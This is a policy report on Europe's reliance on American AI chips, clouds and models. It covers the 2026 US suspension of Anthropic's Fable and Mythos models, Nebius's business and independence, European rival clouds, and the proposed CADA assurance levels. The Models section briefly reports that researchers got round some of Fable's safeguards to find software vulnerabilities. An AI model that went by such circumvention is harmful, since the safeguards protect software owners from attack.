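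No one has yet cut a whole European country off from American clouds. The president could try to do so with the emergency powers behind most American sanctions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. Export controls are a weaker basis, because the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. According to Rozenshtein, the House passed a bill in January 2026 that would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology.

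A general cut-off would do more immediate damage than a ban on chip sales. A Frankfurt bank that rents AI computing power from Microsoft would immediately lose access to machines, software and possibly its only copy of some data. Moving a large organisation to another provider normally takes months or years, and European providers do not have enough spare capacity to take everyone at once.

Microsoft has promised to fight a suspension order in court and to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use. The backup would help only if those partners also had data centres and engineers who knew the software. European governments could seize Microsoft's data centres, but without the company's staff and access keys they might not get the services running for some time.

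### Models

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to AI models for the first time. On 9 June the American developer Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, a sister model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations for defence against cyberattacks. Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

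On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department issued the order through an "is informed" letter, which it could also use to stop chip shipments.

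The legal basis was doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner. It also treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export. Harvard Law Review points out that users get the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority at least plausible, because answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might count as controlled technology.

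One company sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving the courts little time to decide. The legal doubts did not help European customers anyway. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, and Anthropic complied within hours while saying publicly that it disagreed.

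Most European users lost fairly little. They lost Fable three days after getting it and got it back on 1 July, and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Fable and that few businesses needed the very best model. He also notes that public administrations had not yet built American models deeply into their work. A cut-off a few years from now could therefore hurt much more.

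Cyber defenders had more to lose, because Mythos was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Anthropic had decided around the end of May to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). They were still negotiating terms when the order arrived. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA eventually got Mythos 5, but not the newer version 5.1. The order explains only part of the delay, because the negotiations were already slow.

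American organisations got Mythos back first. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed certain American companies and agencies to use it, along with their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A German bank's security team still could not use the model, even though a German engineer at one of those American companies could. Even after the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on when to readmit its international partners, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

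Washington also attached conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the US government on future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. European users' access now depends on an agreement that no European government took part in.

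European politicians reacted angrily. The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Euronews (2026). He also said the episode further illustrated why Europe needs technological sovereignty. Several likely candidates for the French presidency, from Jean-Luc Mélenchon to Jordan Bardella, came to the same conclusion. The French member of parliament Philippe Latombe called the order a clear case of a kill switch.

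The law professor Christakis rejects that description in *The Anthropic episode*. He points to reports that the administration first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone. Export controls were the fastest legal tool available, and they can restrict foreigners but not Americans at home. The order therefore named foreigners even though Americans lost the models too.

His argument is convincing for the order of 12 June, but it does not explain the reopening, when Washington could choose who came first and chose American organisations. Washington probably did not do this out of hostility towards Europe, but allied defenders still had to wait.

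The US government has since extended its involvement beyond Anthropic. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that a framework the White House calls voluntary has become a licensing system in practice.

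Models that Europeans run themselves are much safer from such orders. Once a company has downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run, a US order cannot remove it from the company's servers. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers could stop publishing new ones. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen therefore wants Europe to have several model developers of its own, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

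### How far Washington would go

A total cut-off would be very expensive for American companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in roughly €43 billion from the European cloud market in 2024, and European customers would be slow to return. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argues that even the brief withdrawal of Anthropic's models gave other countries a reason not to build their future on American AI. American security would suffer too. More than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter against the June order, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. If Washington blocked all sales of AI chips to Europe, it would also risk its supply of ASML's machines.

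The record so far is also reassuring, since the Diffusion Rule never took effect and Fable came back after 19 days. But commercial interests don't reliably protect against restrictions. Nvidia lost much of its huge Chinese market to export controls. Shamir mentions that Washington later let the company sell some chips there again because the market mattered, which suggests that lost revenue can help end a restriction even when it doesn't prevent one.

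The United States might gain more from threatening to cut Europe off than from doing so. On 25 August 2025, four days after the joint statement on chip purchases, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. That threat failed. Less than two weeks later, the European Commission fined Google almost €3 billion, and no general limit on chip sales to Europe followed. Other threats may work unnoticed, for example if officials soften a rule before publishing it. The EU's promise to align its technology security with American requirements may reflect such influence, but tariffs were the main pressure behind that deal.

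The table gives a rough judgement of what Europe should expect in the next few years.

| Measure | Closest precedent | How likely it is |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban on chips, clouds or models for Europe | None | Very unlikely without a complete break between the allies |
| Ban on particular people or organisations | International Criminal Court officials | Already happening, and likely to continue |
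| Delay | Mythos 5 for ENISA | Likely for the most capable models |
| Rationing | The AI Diffusion Rule | Possible, especially while chips are scarce |
| Conditions | Anthropic's agreement with Commerce; security terms in the 2025 trade deal | Already happening |

Delay and rationing are hard for Europe to resist. A three-month wait for a model hardly justifies a trade war, though it could matter a lot to a bank under attack. If such waits became normal, American companies would regularly have better tools than their European competitors.

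European researchers disagree about how to prepare for a cutoff. According to The Decoder, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin told the Science Media Center that Europe must develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute does not believe that Europe can compete with models like Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

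Shamir wants Europe to do both, and thinks hosting more computing power would give it leverage because American AI developers are short of capacity. Those developers would have more to lose if Europe retaliated. But the June order applied to people in both Europe and the United States, wherever the servers were, so an American company running its model in a European data centre would still have to obey another order like it.

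## Does a European cloud company such as Nebius reduce dependence?

European governments want more European clouds partly because an American order to Microsoft or Amazon would not bind a Dutch or German company. Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam, it writes its own cloud software, and no American company controls it. But it buys its AI chips from Nvidia, is building most of its new data centres in the United States, and has promised much of their computing power to Microsoft and Meta.

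### How a neocloud makes money

A neocloud rents out its AI chips by the hour or for years at a time, and it has to recover their cost before newer chips push rents down. It therefore usually looks for a large customer first. A typical deal works like this:

1. A customer promises to rent a certain number of chips for several years and to pay even if it doesn't use them all. It may pay part of the money in advance.
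2. The neocloud takes the contract to a bank, which lends against the promised payments. If the customer is Microsoft, the bank worries less about the neocloud's own finances than about whether the chips will arrive and work.
3. The neocloud buys the chips with the loan and the advance.
4. The rent pays off the loan. When the contract ends, the neocloud still owns the chips and rents them out for whatever they can earn.

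In July 2026 Nebius arranged a $775 million loan secured on its assets, at 2.5 percentage points above a benchmark American interest rate, according to The Energy Mag.

For an invented example, suppose a neocloud buys 1,000 Nvidia B300s on these terms:

- Each chip costs $40,000, plus $20,000 for its share of the servers, network and storage, so the total is $60 million.
- Customers pay $4 per chip per hour and rent the chips 90% of the time, or 7,884 hours a year.
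- Data-centre rent, electricity and staff cost $8 million a year, however busy the chips are.
- A $45 million loan at 9%, repaid in equal parts over three years, costs $8 million in interest.
- After five years the chips are worthless.

The chips bring in $31.5 million a year. After running costs, $23.5 million is left, so the company recovers its $60 million in a little over two and a half years. Its earnings after that depend on the length of the contract and the price of older chips.

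| What happens | Result over five years, after interest |
|---|---|
| The price stays at $4 for all five years | $50 million profit |
| Three years at $4, then two at $1.50 | $10 million profit |
| Two years at $4, then three at $1.50 | $10 million loss |
| The price stays at $4, but customers rent the chips only 60% of the time | $3 million loss |

The third year of the contract is worth almost $20 million and turns a loss into a profit. Microsoft can easily promise three or five years of rent, but few European start-ups can, and a bank would not lend much against their promise. A neocloud that wants to grow quickly therefore has a strong reason to seek American technology companies as customers, wherever its headquarters are. Two-thirds of the $60 million also goes to Nvidia, regardless of who owns the neocloud.

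Nebius has lately had better terms than these. Its recent contracts of one to three years earn back the investment in 19 months, down from 22 a quarter earlier, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). That calculation uses revenue before deducting electricity, staff and interest. On the same basis, the chips in the example take 23 months, or 31 after deducting running costs. Nebius assumes that its computing equipment will last five years. If the equipment became worthless after four, yearly depreciation would be 25% higher.

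### From Yandex to Nebius

Nebius is what remained of Yandex outside Russia. Yandex runs Russia's most popular search engine, but its parent company, Yandex N.V., was Dutch and had been listed on Nasdaq, an American stock exchange, since 2011. Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Nasdaq halted trading in Yandex's shares. The halt allowed investors who had lent the company $1.25 billion to demand early repayment. In June the EU imposed sanctions on Arkady Volozh, Yandex's co-founder and chief executive, and he resigned.

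Volozh condemned the invasion in 2023, and the EU lifted the sanctions the following March. By then the Dutch parent had agreed to sell its Russian business to Russian investors for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion. The Russian government required a discount of at least half. The sale closed in July 2024. The parent kept a data centre in Finland, a team of cloud engineers and several smaller businesses, including a developer of self-driving cars. It renamed itself Nebius Group, with Volozh again in charge, and its shares resumed trading on Nasdaq that October.

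The company became easier for European customers to trust when it gave up a business that the Russian government could put under pressure. But it also spent 32 months cut off from an American exchange where it had raised money, and Nebius now needs that exchange far more than Yandex did.

Volozh holds shares with ten votes each, so he has much more influence than his stake in the capital would give him. This is an advantage for European governments because an American company could hardly take over Nebius against his will, but it also means that much depends on his decisions.

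### Growth on other people's money

Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported on 12 November that Nebius's quarterly revenue had grown 571% in a year. Revenue reached $981 million, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). Nebius made an operating profit of $50 million that quarter but lost $37.5 million overall, mainly because it paid $112.5 million in interest. Its reported profit of $393 million for the first nine months of the year included a gain of $781 million from revaluing its stakes in other companies.

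Nebius expects to invest $27 billion in 2026, about nine times its revenue. For 2027 it plans to invest $40 billion to $45 billion and forecasts revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion, roughly four times its 2026 revenue. It hopes to stop losing money before tax by the end of that year.

Customers are paying for much of this in advance. Nebius expects prepayments of about $10 billion in 2026 and $17 billion to $20 billion in 2027. Prepayments covered 50% to 60% of the investment that new contracts required in the second quarter, and all of it in the third quarter for contracts that met Nebius's criteria.

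Prepayments and loans secured on customer contracts should cover 75% to 85% of the investment planned for 2027, according to 金融界. ServerNews counts the company's own cash in that share, which would leave Nebius less room to raise the rest. Either way, another $6 billion to $11 billion must come from elsewhere. Selling shares to raise it has become more expensive. Earlier in 2026 Nebius raised $2.8 billion by selling 12.7 million shares at an average of $223.60. At the 12 November closing price of $128.64, raising the same sum would have taken about 22 million shares.

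In a note on the results, analysts at the American bank Morgan Stanley named financing and delays at data centres that Nebius rents from other companies as their two main worries, according to 金融界's *AI算力需求强劲难掩数据中心交付延迟风险 大摩维持Nebius(NBIS.US)“持股观望”评级及144美元目标价* (2026). Several of these data centres, including the later stages of its New Jersey site, will now open in the first half of 2027. ServerNews reports that the customer contracts for the delayed sites remain in force. But the revenue will arrive later, and Nebius now expects its 2026 revenue to be at the bottom of its forecast range of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion.

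### Contracted, connected and active power

Cloud companies often give their size in megawatts, because they install several generations of chips and electricity limits them all. Nebius's figures vary greatly with the stage of construction.

| Stage | Meaning | Nebius in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted | The company has secured land and a power supply | 4 gigawatts, with a target of 5 by the end of the year |
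| Connected | Chips are running there, or engineers could install them now | Target of 0.8 to 1 gigawatt by the end of the year, set before the latest delays |
| Active | Chips are running | Perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 gigawatts in the third quarter |

The Energy Mag warns against confusing contracted power with working computing capacity. The definition of connected power comes from Nebius's August 2025 conference call, recorded by Fintool.

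The active figure in the table is an estimate. The cloud business took in $974 million in the third quarter, or $3.9 billion at a yearly rate. The newest contracts bring in more than $25 million a year for each megawatt, and older ones less. If the average megawatt brought in between $10 million and $20 million a year, about 195 to 390 megawatts would have been in use.

Nebius's target for contracted power has also grown much faster than its target for connected power. In August 2025 it aimed to contract more than 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. It raised that target to 2.5 gigawatts in November, according to Converge Digest (2025), and to 5 gigawatts by August 2026. During those last nine months, the target for connected power, which Nebius expected to be able to switch on by the end of 2026, stayed at 800 megawatts to 1 gigawatt, as Rivkin's investment note *Nebius Group (NASDAQ:NBIS)* confirms.

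Most of the 5 gigawatts does not exist yet, and most of it will be outside Europe. Comparing it with the 12 gigawatts of all data centres in the EU would therefore mislead European policymakers about how much capacity it adds in Europe.

### Where the data centres are

In 2025 Nebius owned one working data centre, in the Finnish town of Mäntsälä. It rented space in France, the United Kingdom, Iceland, Israel and the United States, and opened the first part of a site that a partner was building for it in New Jersey. A map in Nebius' *2025 Sustainability Report* also shows new locations in Spain, Pennsylvania, Oklahoma, Alabama and Minnesota. The five European countries on the map do not include the Netherlands or Germany.

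| Region | In operation at the end of 2025 | Largest new sites, with planned size |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Finland, France, United Kingdom, Iceland | Lappeenranta, Finland (310 megawatts); Béthune, France (240 megawatts); Spain |
| United States | New Jersey, Kansas City | Independence, Missouri (1.2 gigawatts); Pennsylvania (1.2 gigawatts); Alabama (300 megawatts) |
| Middle East | Israel | |

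Nebius was still mainly a European operation in 2025, when it used about 232 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Its site in Mäntsälä, Finland, piped 19.5 gigawatt-hours of waste heat to the town's homes. That was equal to a fifth of the electricity the site consumed, so it must have used about 98 gigawatt-hours, or 42% of the company's total. Adding the sites in France, Iceland and the United Kingdom probably brings Europe's share to more than half.

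The new sites will reverse this. The two gigawatt-scale American campuses account for 2.4 of the 4 gigawatts under contract, or 60%. Mäntsälä, which Nebius has been expanding to 75 megawatts, and the two large projects in Lappeenranta and Béthune together come to 625 megawatts, about 16%. The rented sites and Spain would add to that, but Europe's share is unlikely to be much above a fifth.

The American campuses are far from finished. Nebius (2026) reports that it broke ground on a site of about 400 acres in Independence on 12 May 2026. Two days later, Volozh announced the Pennsylvania site on a call and said Nebius was "building an AI-native hyperscaler" (MarketBeat, 2026). If grid connections or permits delayed the American projects, Europe's share would fall more slowly, but only because Nebius as a whole would be growing more slowly.

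There are good commercial reasons to build in America. It has cheaper electricity, larger sites, and the customers who sign the biggest contracts.

### Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia

Nebius's September 2025 contract with Microsoft is worth $17.4 billion until 2031, or $19.4 billion if Microsoft takes extra capacity. The chips are at the site in Vineland, New Jersey, where later stages are now behind schedule. If Nebius misses the agreed dates and cannot offer a substitute, Microsoft may cancel the affected part of the contract. Nebius (2025) announced its first contract with Meta that November, for about $3 billion over five years. Volozh said then that the company had sold all its capacity.

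Nebius signed a second agreement with Meta in March 2026. Meta will pay $12 billion over five years for chips reserved for its use at several locations, starting in early 2027. It also promised to buy up to $15 billion of capacity in other new Nebius data centres if Nebius cannot sell it to anyone else. This promise lets Nebius borrow and build without knowing who its smaller customers will be. Those customers, some of them European, get the first chance to rent the chips in these other data centres.

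The firm parts of these contracts total more than $32 billion. Nebius's backlog of signed but undelivered work was $38.7 billion at the end of September, so Microsoft and Meta must account for around three-quarters of it, even after subtracting what Nebius has already delivered. Nebius says it has signed more than $12 billion of new contracts since the third quarter began. The backlog grew by only $1.2 billion between June and September, so Nebius presumably signed most of the new contracts in October and November, and the two companies' share has probably fallen since September.

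Nvidia is Nebius's main supplier and also one of its shareholders. It took part in a $700 million share sale in December 2024 and agreed in March 2026 to invest another $2 billion, for roughly 8% of the company. Critics call such deals circular, because the money comes back to Nvidia when the neocloud buys chips. The $2 billion can explain at most a little of Nebius's growth, since the company is spending $27 billion in 2026. But a good relationship with Nvidia may be worth more than the cash when chips are scarce. Nvidia has reason to help neoclouds because Amazon, Google and Microsoft design chips that compete with its products.

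Nebius has also begun looking for ways to grow with less of its own money. In July 2026 it said it would run its cloud in data centres that belong to partners. Quartr's *Nebius (NBIS) Q2 2026 earnings summary* calls this an "asset-light" model. In such arrangements the partner typically pays for the building, and often for the chips, while the cloud company brings the software and the customers. This could be useful for Europe. A telephone company or government with money and a grid connection, but no experience of running AI chips, could own the equipment and have a European specialist operate it, although the chips would still have to come from Nvidia.

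### How independent Nebius is

Nebius scores very differently on supply, law, ownership and money.

| Kind of dependence | Dependence on the United States | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | High | Nvidia designs its AI chips |
| Law | Medium | It is a Dutch company, but with large American operations |
| Ownership | Low | Its founder has outsized voting power and no American company controls it |
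| Money | High | Its largest customers and its stock exchange are American |

The best argument that Nebius helps Europe is that it can run a large AI cloud without an American operator. If the US government ordered Microsoft to suspend a Finnish customer, that order would not apply to Nebius's engineers in Mäntsälä, and the chips there would keep working. A European government could also deal with the company's management in Amsterdam under European law.

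This ability is rare in Europe. Nebius designs its own servers and writes the software that divides thousands of chips among customers. In its tests, one of its servers drew 8.2 kilowatts, while a comparable machine from another manufacturer drew 10. It also says that a cluster of 3,000 of its chips runs for an average of 56.6 hours between failures, compared with a typical 9.8 hours elsewhere. The company has an interest in choosing flattering comparisons, but others have measured its machines too. In June 2026, its machine in Iceland ranked 15th on the Top500 list of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

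American orders help pay for these engineers. They also make Nebius a large customer of Nvidia, which should give it higher priority for chips than a company that served only Europe. Without Microsoft and Meta as customers, Nebius might be more European but too small to do much about Europe's dependence.

However, Nebius says it buys the processors, storage drives and network equipment for its servers from outside suppliers, even though it designs the servers itself. If the US government stopped sales of AI chips to Europe, Nebius's Finnish and French sites would become outdated, like any other European data centre. Its American sites could presumably still get new chips, so the company would have a strong reason to move even more of its business to the US.

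Nebius also has less legal protection than its Dutch headquarters suggests. It has data centres and staff in the United States, so it may well fall under the CLOUD Act. If it does, an American court's power to demand data stored in Finland would depend partly on who inside the company can access it. Nebius's American ties could also count against it when governments sort clouds into CADA's assurance levels.

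In a serious dispute, Nebius might obey the US government even where it had no legal duty to, as large European companies did over Iran. It has more to lose than most of those companies had, because its American customers have paid billions of dollars in advance and its loans depend on those customers' contracts. If the American income stopped, Nebius could hardly pay its debts, and creditors might take over its European data centres as well.

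Nebius is therefore more useful in a limited dispute with the United States than in a complete break. It gives Europeans an alternative if the US government targets one organisation or one American provider, but much less protection against a ban on chips or a threat aimed at Nebius itself.

### How much capacity Europeans can use

European developers do not need to rent chips in Europe. A company in Lyon can train a model in Kansas City, because a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters when training takes weeks. So how much capacity Nebius still has for sale matters more than which continent it is on.

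If payments are spread evenly over each contract's term, Microsoft would pay Nebius about $3.5 billion a year and Meta, under two contracts, about $3 billion. Together that would be roughly half of the revenue Nebius expects in 2027. Among its other customers, the newest large ones 金融界 names are Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake, all American software companies. European customers will therefore account for less than half of the revenue, and probably much less.

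Nebius's European sites give another upper limit, this time on the computing power physically in Europe. If the sites have about 100 megawatts running, and each B300 needs about 2 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, they could run 50,000 B300s. Those would equal 125,000 H100s, or about 9% of the AI computing power now in the EU. The real figure must be lower, because many of the installed chips are older and some of the customers are not European. Nebius's announced contracts and results don't allow a closer estimate.

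Nebius has no obligation to favour European customers. In the second quarter of 2026 it auctioned some of its capacity, at a price 15% above the previous record for Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Auctioned capacity goes to the highest bidder, and well-funded American developers can usually outbid a European start-up or university. Volozh said in August that Nebius could already sell, on its current terms, everything it planned to build in 2027, according to 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026).

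Nebius supports smaller customers on a modest scale. In 2025 it gave 440 start-ups $2.1 million of free computing, or about $4,800 each. At $4 per chip-hour, that pays for an eight-chip server for about six days.

Demand could also be less secure than it looks. Emarketer analyst Jacob Bourne, quoted by Euronext, asked how "diversified and durable" it would be beyond the AI industry. If American AI companies cut back, Europeans could rent chips cheaply for a while, but the drop in demand might bankrupt the company that owned the chips.

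### Other European AI clouds

Nebius's European competitors also use Nvidia chips. They differ in who buys their computing power and where they install it.

| Company | AI chips announced | Location | Main users | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale, United Kingdom | About 190,000 for Microsoft | Texas, Norway, United Kingdom, Portugal | Microsoft | Private investors, including Nvidia |
| Mistral, France | 13,800 in its first large data centre | Near Paris; Sweden from 2027 | Mistral itself and its customers | Founders, ASML, American funds, Nvidia |
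| Deutsche Telekom's industrial AI cloud, Germany | About 10,000 | Munich | German industry | German state (about 28%), other shareholders |
| OVHcloud, France | A small part of a general cloud | Mainly France; also Canada and elsewhere | European companies and public bodies | Founding Klaba family |
| Scaleway, France | A few thousand | Mainly France | Start-ups and other businesses | The French telecoms group iliad |

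Nscale resembles Nebius most. Under its 2025 agreements with Microsoft, about 54% of the chips (104,000) go to Texas. The rest go to Norway, the United Kingdom and Portugal, but Microsoft has reserved them, so a European developer who wants to use them will probably have to become a Microsoft customer.

Mistral builds computing power mainly for its own AI models. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million, largely from European banks, to buy 13,800 chips. Lenders therefore don't always need an American customer as security, though Mistral's loan is tiny compared with the sums Nebius raises. The capacity is also likely to be useful to Europeans, because Mistral sells many of its models and services to European companies and governments.

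Deutsche Telekom opened its industrial AI cloud in Munich in early 2026, as part of a roughly €1 billion project with Nvidia. SAP supplies part of the software, and the intended customers are manufacturers that want to simulate products or train robots. Of the larger projects, this one comes closest to a cloud with European owners, sites and users. Yet Deutsche Telekom earns most of its revenue from T-Mobile US, in which it holds a majority stake, so the US government could put pressure on the company through that business without controlling the Munich data centre.

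A foreign subsidiary can cause legal trouble for a European cloud company, as it did for OVHcloud. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order, addressed to OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary, for customer data stored on servers in France and other countries. A Canadian judge upheld the order the following year, although French law restricts handing over such data outside official channels. A company as international as Nebius could face similar conflicts with the United States. Scaleway is less exposed because its business is concentrated in Europe.

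Providers that rely more on European customers tend to have less AI computing power. Nebius's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than three-quarters of OVHcloud's total revenue in its 2025 financial year. Much of the difference arises because neoclouds need large contracts to get large loans, and European buyers have signed few of those contracts. A German manufacturer that wants protection from American orders would probably do better with Scaleway or Deutsche Telekom than with Nebius. A European developer that needs 20,000 new chips within a few months would have to ask Nebius, Nscale or an American hyperscaler, and might find that Microsoft or Meta had already taken the capacity.

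## Can procurement law shift Europe to clouds it controls?

European cloud companies have few customers at home whose contracts are large enough to borrow against. The European Commission wants to make public bodies better customers through the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). Ministries, courts, public hospitals and town halls would have to use cloud services that meet one of four Union assurance levels. The two strictest levels exclude most providers under foreign control, so the effect on the market depends largely on how many public services need those levels.

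### What each level requires

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria. A service must meet the requirements of its own level and every level below it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Company, machines and data in the EU; the buyer can allow exceptions for machines and data | Staff and technical support too | As level 2 | As level 2, with no exceptions for sensitive data |
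| Staff | No rule | EU citizens if the buyer requires it | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Ownership | Any | Any, with safeguards | No foreign control, except from recognised countries | No foreign control |
| Software | No duty to report unexploited flaws to a foreign government | Full list of components; audits of foreign code; a plan for replacing it | As level 2 | No foreign control over any component |
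| Foreign orders | No general protection | Safeguards against foreign access, shutdowns and sanctions | The same safeguards for providers from recognised countries | No foreign owner to receive an order |
| Who checks | The provider | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |

An American company can reach level 1 through a European subsidiary. Its engineers in Seattle may still provide technical support if the provider can trace what they do. The rule on software flaws mainly affects Chinese-controlled providers, because China has required companies since 2021 to report newly discovered flaws to the government within 48 hours.

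Level 2 is the hardest to interpret. A foreign-controlled provider can qualify if it prevents its owner from restricting the service, a foreign state from reading customer data, and anyone abroad from shutting the service down. It must also be able to refuse to enforce foreign sanctions that are not legitimate under EU or national law. Auditors should ask for proof that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign demand for data. For example, a separate European company might hold the encryption keys, employ everyone with administrator access and test each update before installing it, so that its American parent would have no means of carrying out an order.

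At level 3, a foreign-controlled provider is out unless the Commission has recognised its home country. (The annex refers to the wrong article for this, one of several drafting errors.) The country must meet six conditions:

- The EU has decided that it protects personal data adequately.
- It has no laws that give it improper access to other data.
- It cannot make providers disrupt a service or enforce sanctions that are not legitimate under EU or national law.
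- It does not hold back state-of-the-art technology.
- Its market is open to European clouds.
- European clouds can compete for its public contracts on equal terms.

The United States would fail the third condition because of its sanctions laws. Its June 2026 order against foreign use of Anthropic's models suggests that it would fail the fourth too. Britain, Canada and Japan have their own sanctions, and the proposal does not explain when the EU would regard those as legitimate. Switzerland, which mostly copies EU sanctions, may have the best chance.

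Level 4 has no exception for recognised countries, and it bars foreign companies from having effective control over the design, maintenance or development of any software component. This could rule out Linux, the open-source operating system that most clouds run on, because the foundation behind it is American and many of its main developers work for American companies. A provider could argue that nobody controls code that anyone may copy and develop further, but the annex does not settle the point.

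### Who decides which level a service needs

National governments would make the first decision, and EU institutions would do the same for themselves. For a public hospital in Portugal, the process would run as follows:

1. Within a year of the law's entry into force, the Portuguese government lists the public activities that use the cloud and help preserve "public order". They can be in sectors such as health, energy and transport, or in defence, policing, justice and border control.
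2. If the hospital's patient records are on the list, the government chooses level 2, 3 or 4. It considers how sensitive the data is and what would happen if a foreign state read it or the service stopped.
3. It sends the result to the Commission within three months. The Commission can set a different level if it thinks the government's choice is wrong.
4. If the hospital's present cloud falls short, the hospital has at most 12 months to move.

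Activities that are not on the list need only level 1. The government would repeat the exercise every two years.

Defence can fall under level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission's future guidance must explain how governments should use the highest level for the most critical activities, including defence. A command system would therefore probably need level 4, but an army's payroll might not. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so some governments may object to the Commission making the final decision here.

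A public body could use an unrecognised service if no adequate recognised one existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had brought no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. Buyers might need the first exception straight away, because public bodies must start using recognised services when the law starts to apply, and governments have until then to name the authorities that recognise them. An authority then has 60 days to examine an application, and authorities in other countries have another 60 to object.

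Private companies in critical sectors such as energy and banking may carry out similar assessments. The Commission could later make them compulsory.

### Three clouds compared

The table applies the levels to Microsoft's ordinary cloud region in Frankfurt, Nebius's data centre in Finland and OVHcloud's data centres in France. The results are only likely ones, because auditors would see contracts and access records that are not public.

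| Level | Microsoft, Frankfurt | Nebius, Finland | OVHcloud, France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| 2 | Not in its ordinary form; a separate version might qualify | Unclear: who can operate it from abroad? | Probably, if its foreign subsidiaries have no access |
| 3 | No, unless the Commission recognises the United States | Unclear: do American companies control it? | Probably, for a service run only by EU citizens |
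| 4 | No | Unlikely on Nvidia chips | Depends on the software |

Microsoft has difficulty at level 2 because the CLOUD Act can oblige it to hand over data stored in Germany. A version of its cloud that is more separate, run by a European company with its own staff, might do better. The European Commission says in the proposal that the special versions now on sale do not solve the core problem. But Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), conclude that level 2 still leaves room for "sovereign" clouds that involve American hyperscalers. They seem to be right about the criteria, which would be pointless if no foreign-controlled provider could ever meet them.

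At level 2, Nebius would have to show that nobody in its American or Israeli operations can administer the Finnish site or read its customers' data. Its site in Iceland may not qualify, because the criteria require machines to be in the EU, which Iceland has not joined. But Iceland adopts many EU market laws, and the Commission has marked this law as relevant to it.

Nebius's eligibility for Level 3 depends on whether foreign companies control it. The auditor must examine every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, which would include Nvidia if its stake is about 8%. The auditor also looks at vetoes, board seats, and commercial or financial ties that give as much power as ownership. A very important long-term supply or credit agreement can count, especially if the supplier or customer also owns shares. Nvidia is both a shareholder and Nebius's main supplier, while Microsoft and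 Meta account for much of its order book. These ties don't prove control, and an auditor could reasonably decide either way.

The ownership test concerns foreign states and foreign legal entities, so the votes of Nebius's founder, Arkady Volozh, might not be a problem, whatever his nationality. Shares he held through a foreign company or trust could be.

A French founding family controls OVHcloud. Its weak point is its foreign subsidiaries, since the Canadian police order for data in France went to its Canadian subsidiary. At level 2 and above, such a subsidiary must have no access to customer data and must pass foreign requests to the European company. At level 4, the result could vary by product. OVHcloud's private cloud based on VMware, software from the American company Broadcom, would fail, while its services based on open-source software would have a better chance.

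### What the levels leave out about chips

None of the four levels takes into account who designed or made the chips, because the annex excludes hardware from the criteria, except that the machines must be in the EU. A data centre could therefore have the highest grade for sovereignty and still depend on Nvidia and TSMC for every new processor. Without this exclusion, though, hardly any AI cloud in Europe could reach level 4.

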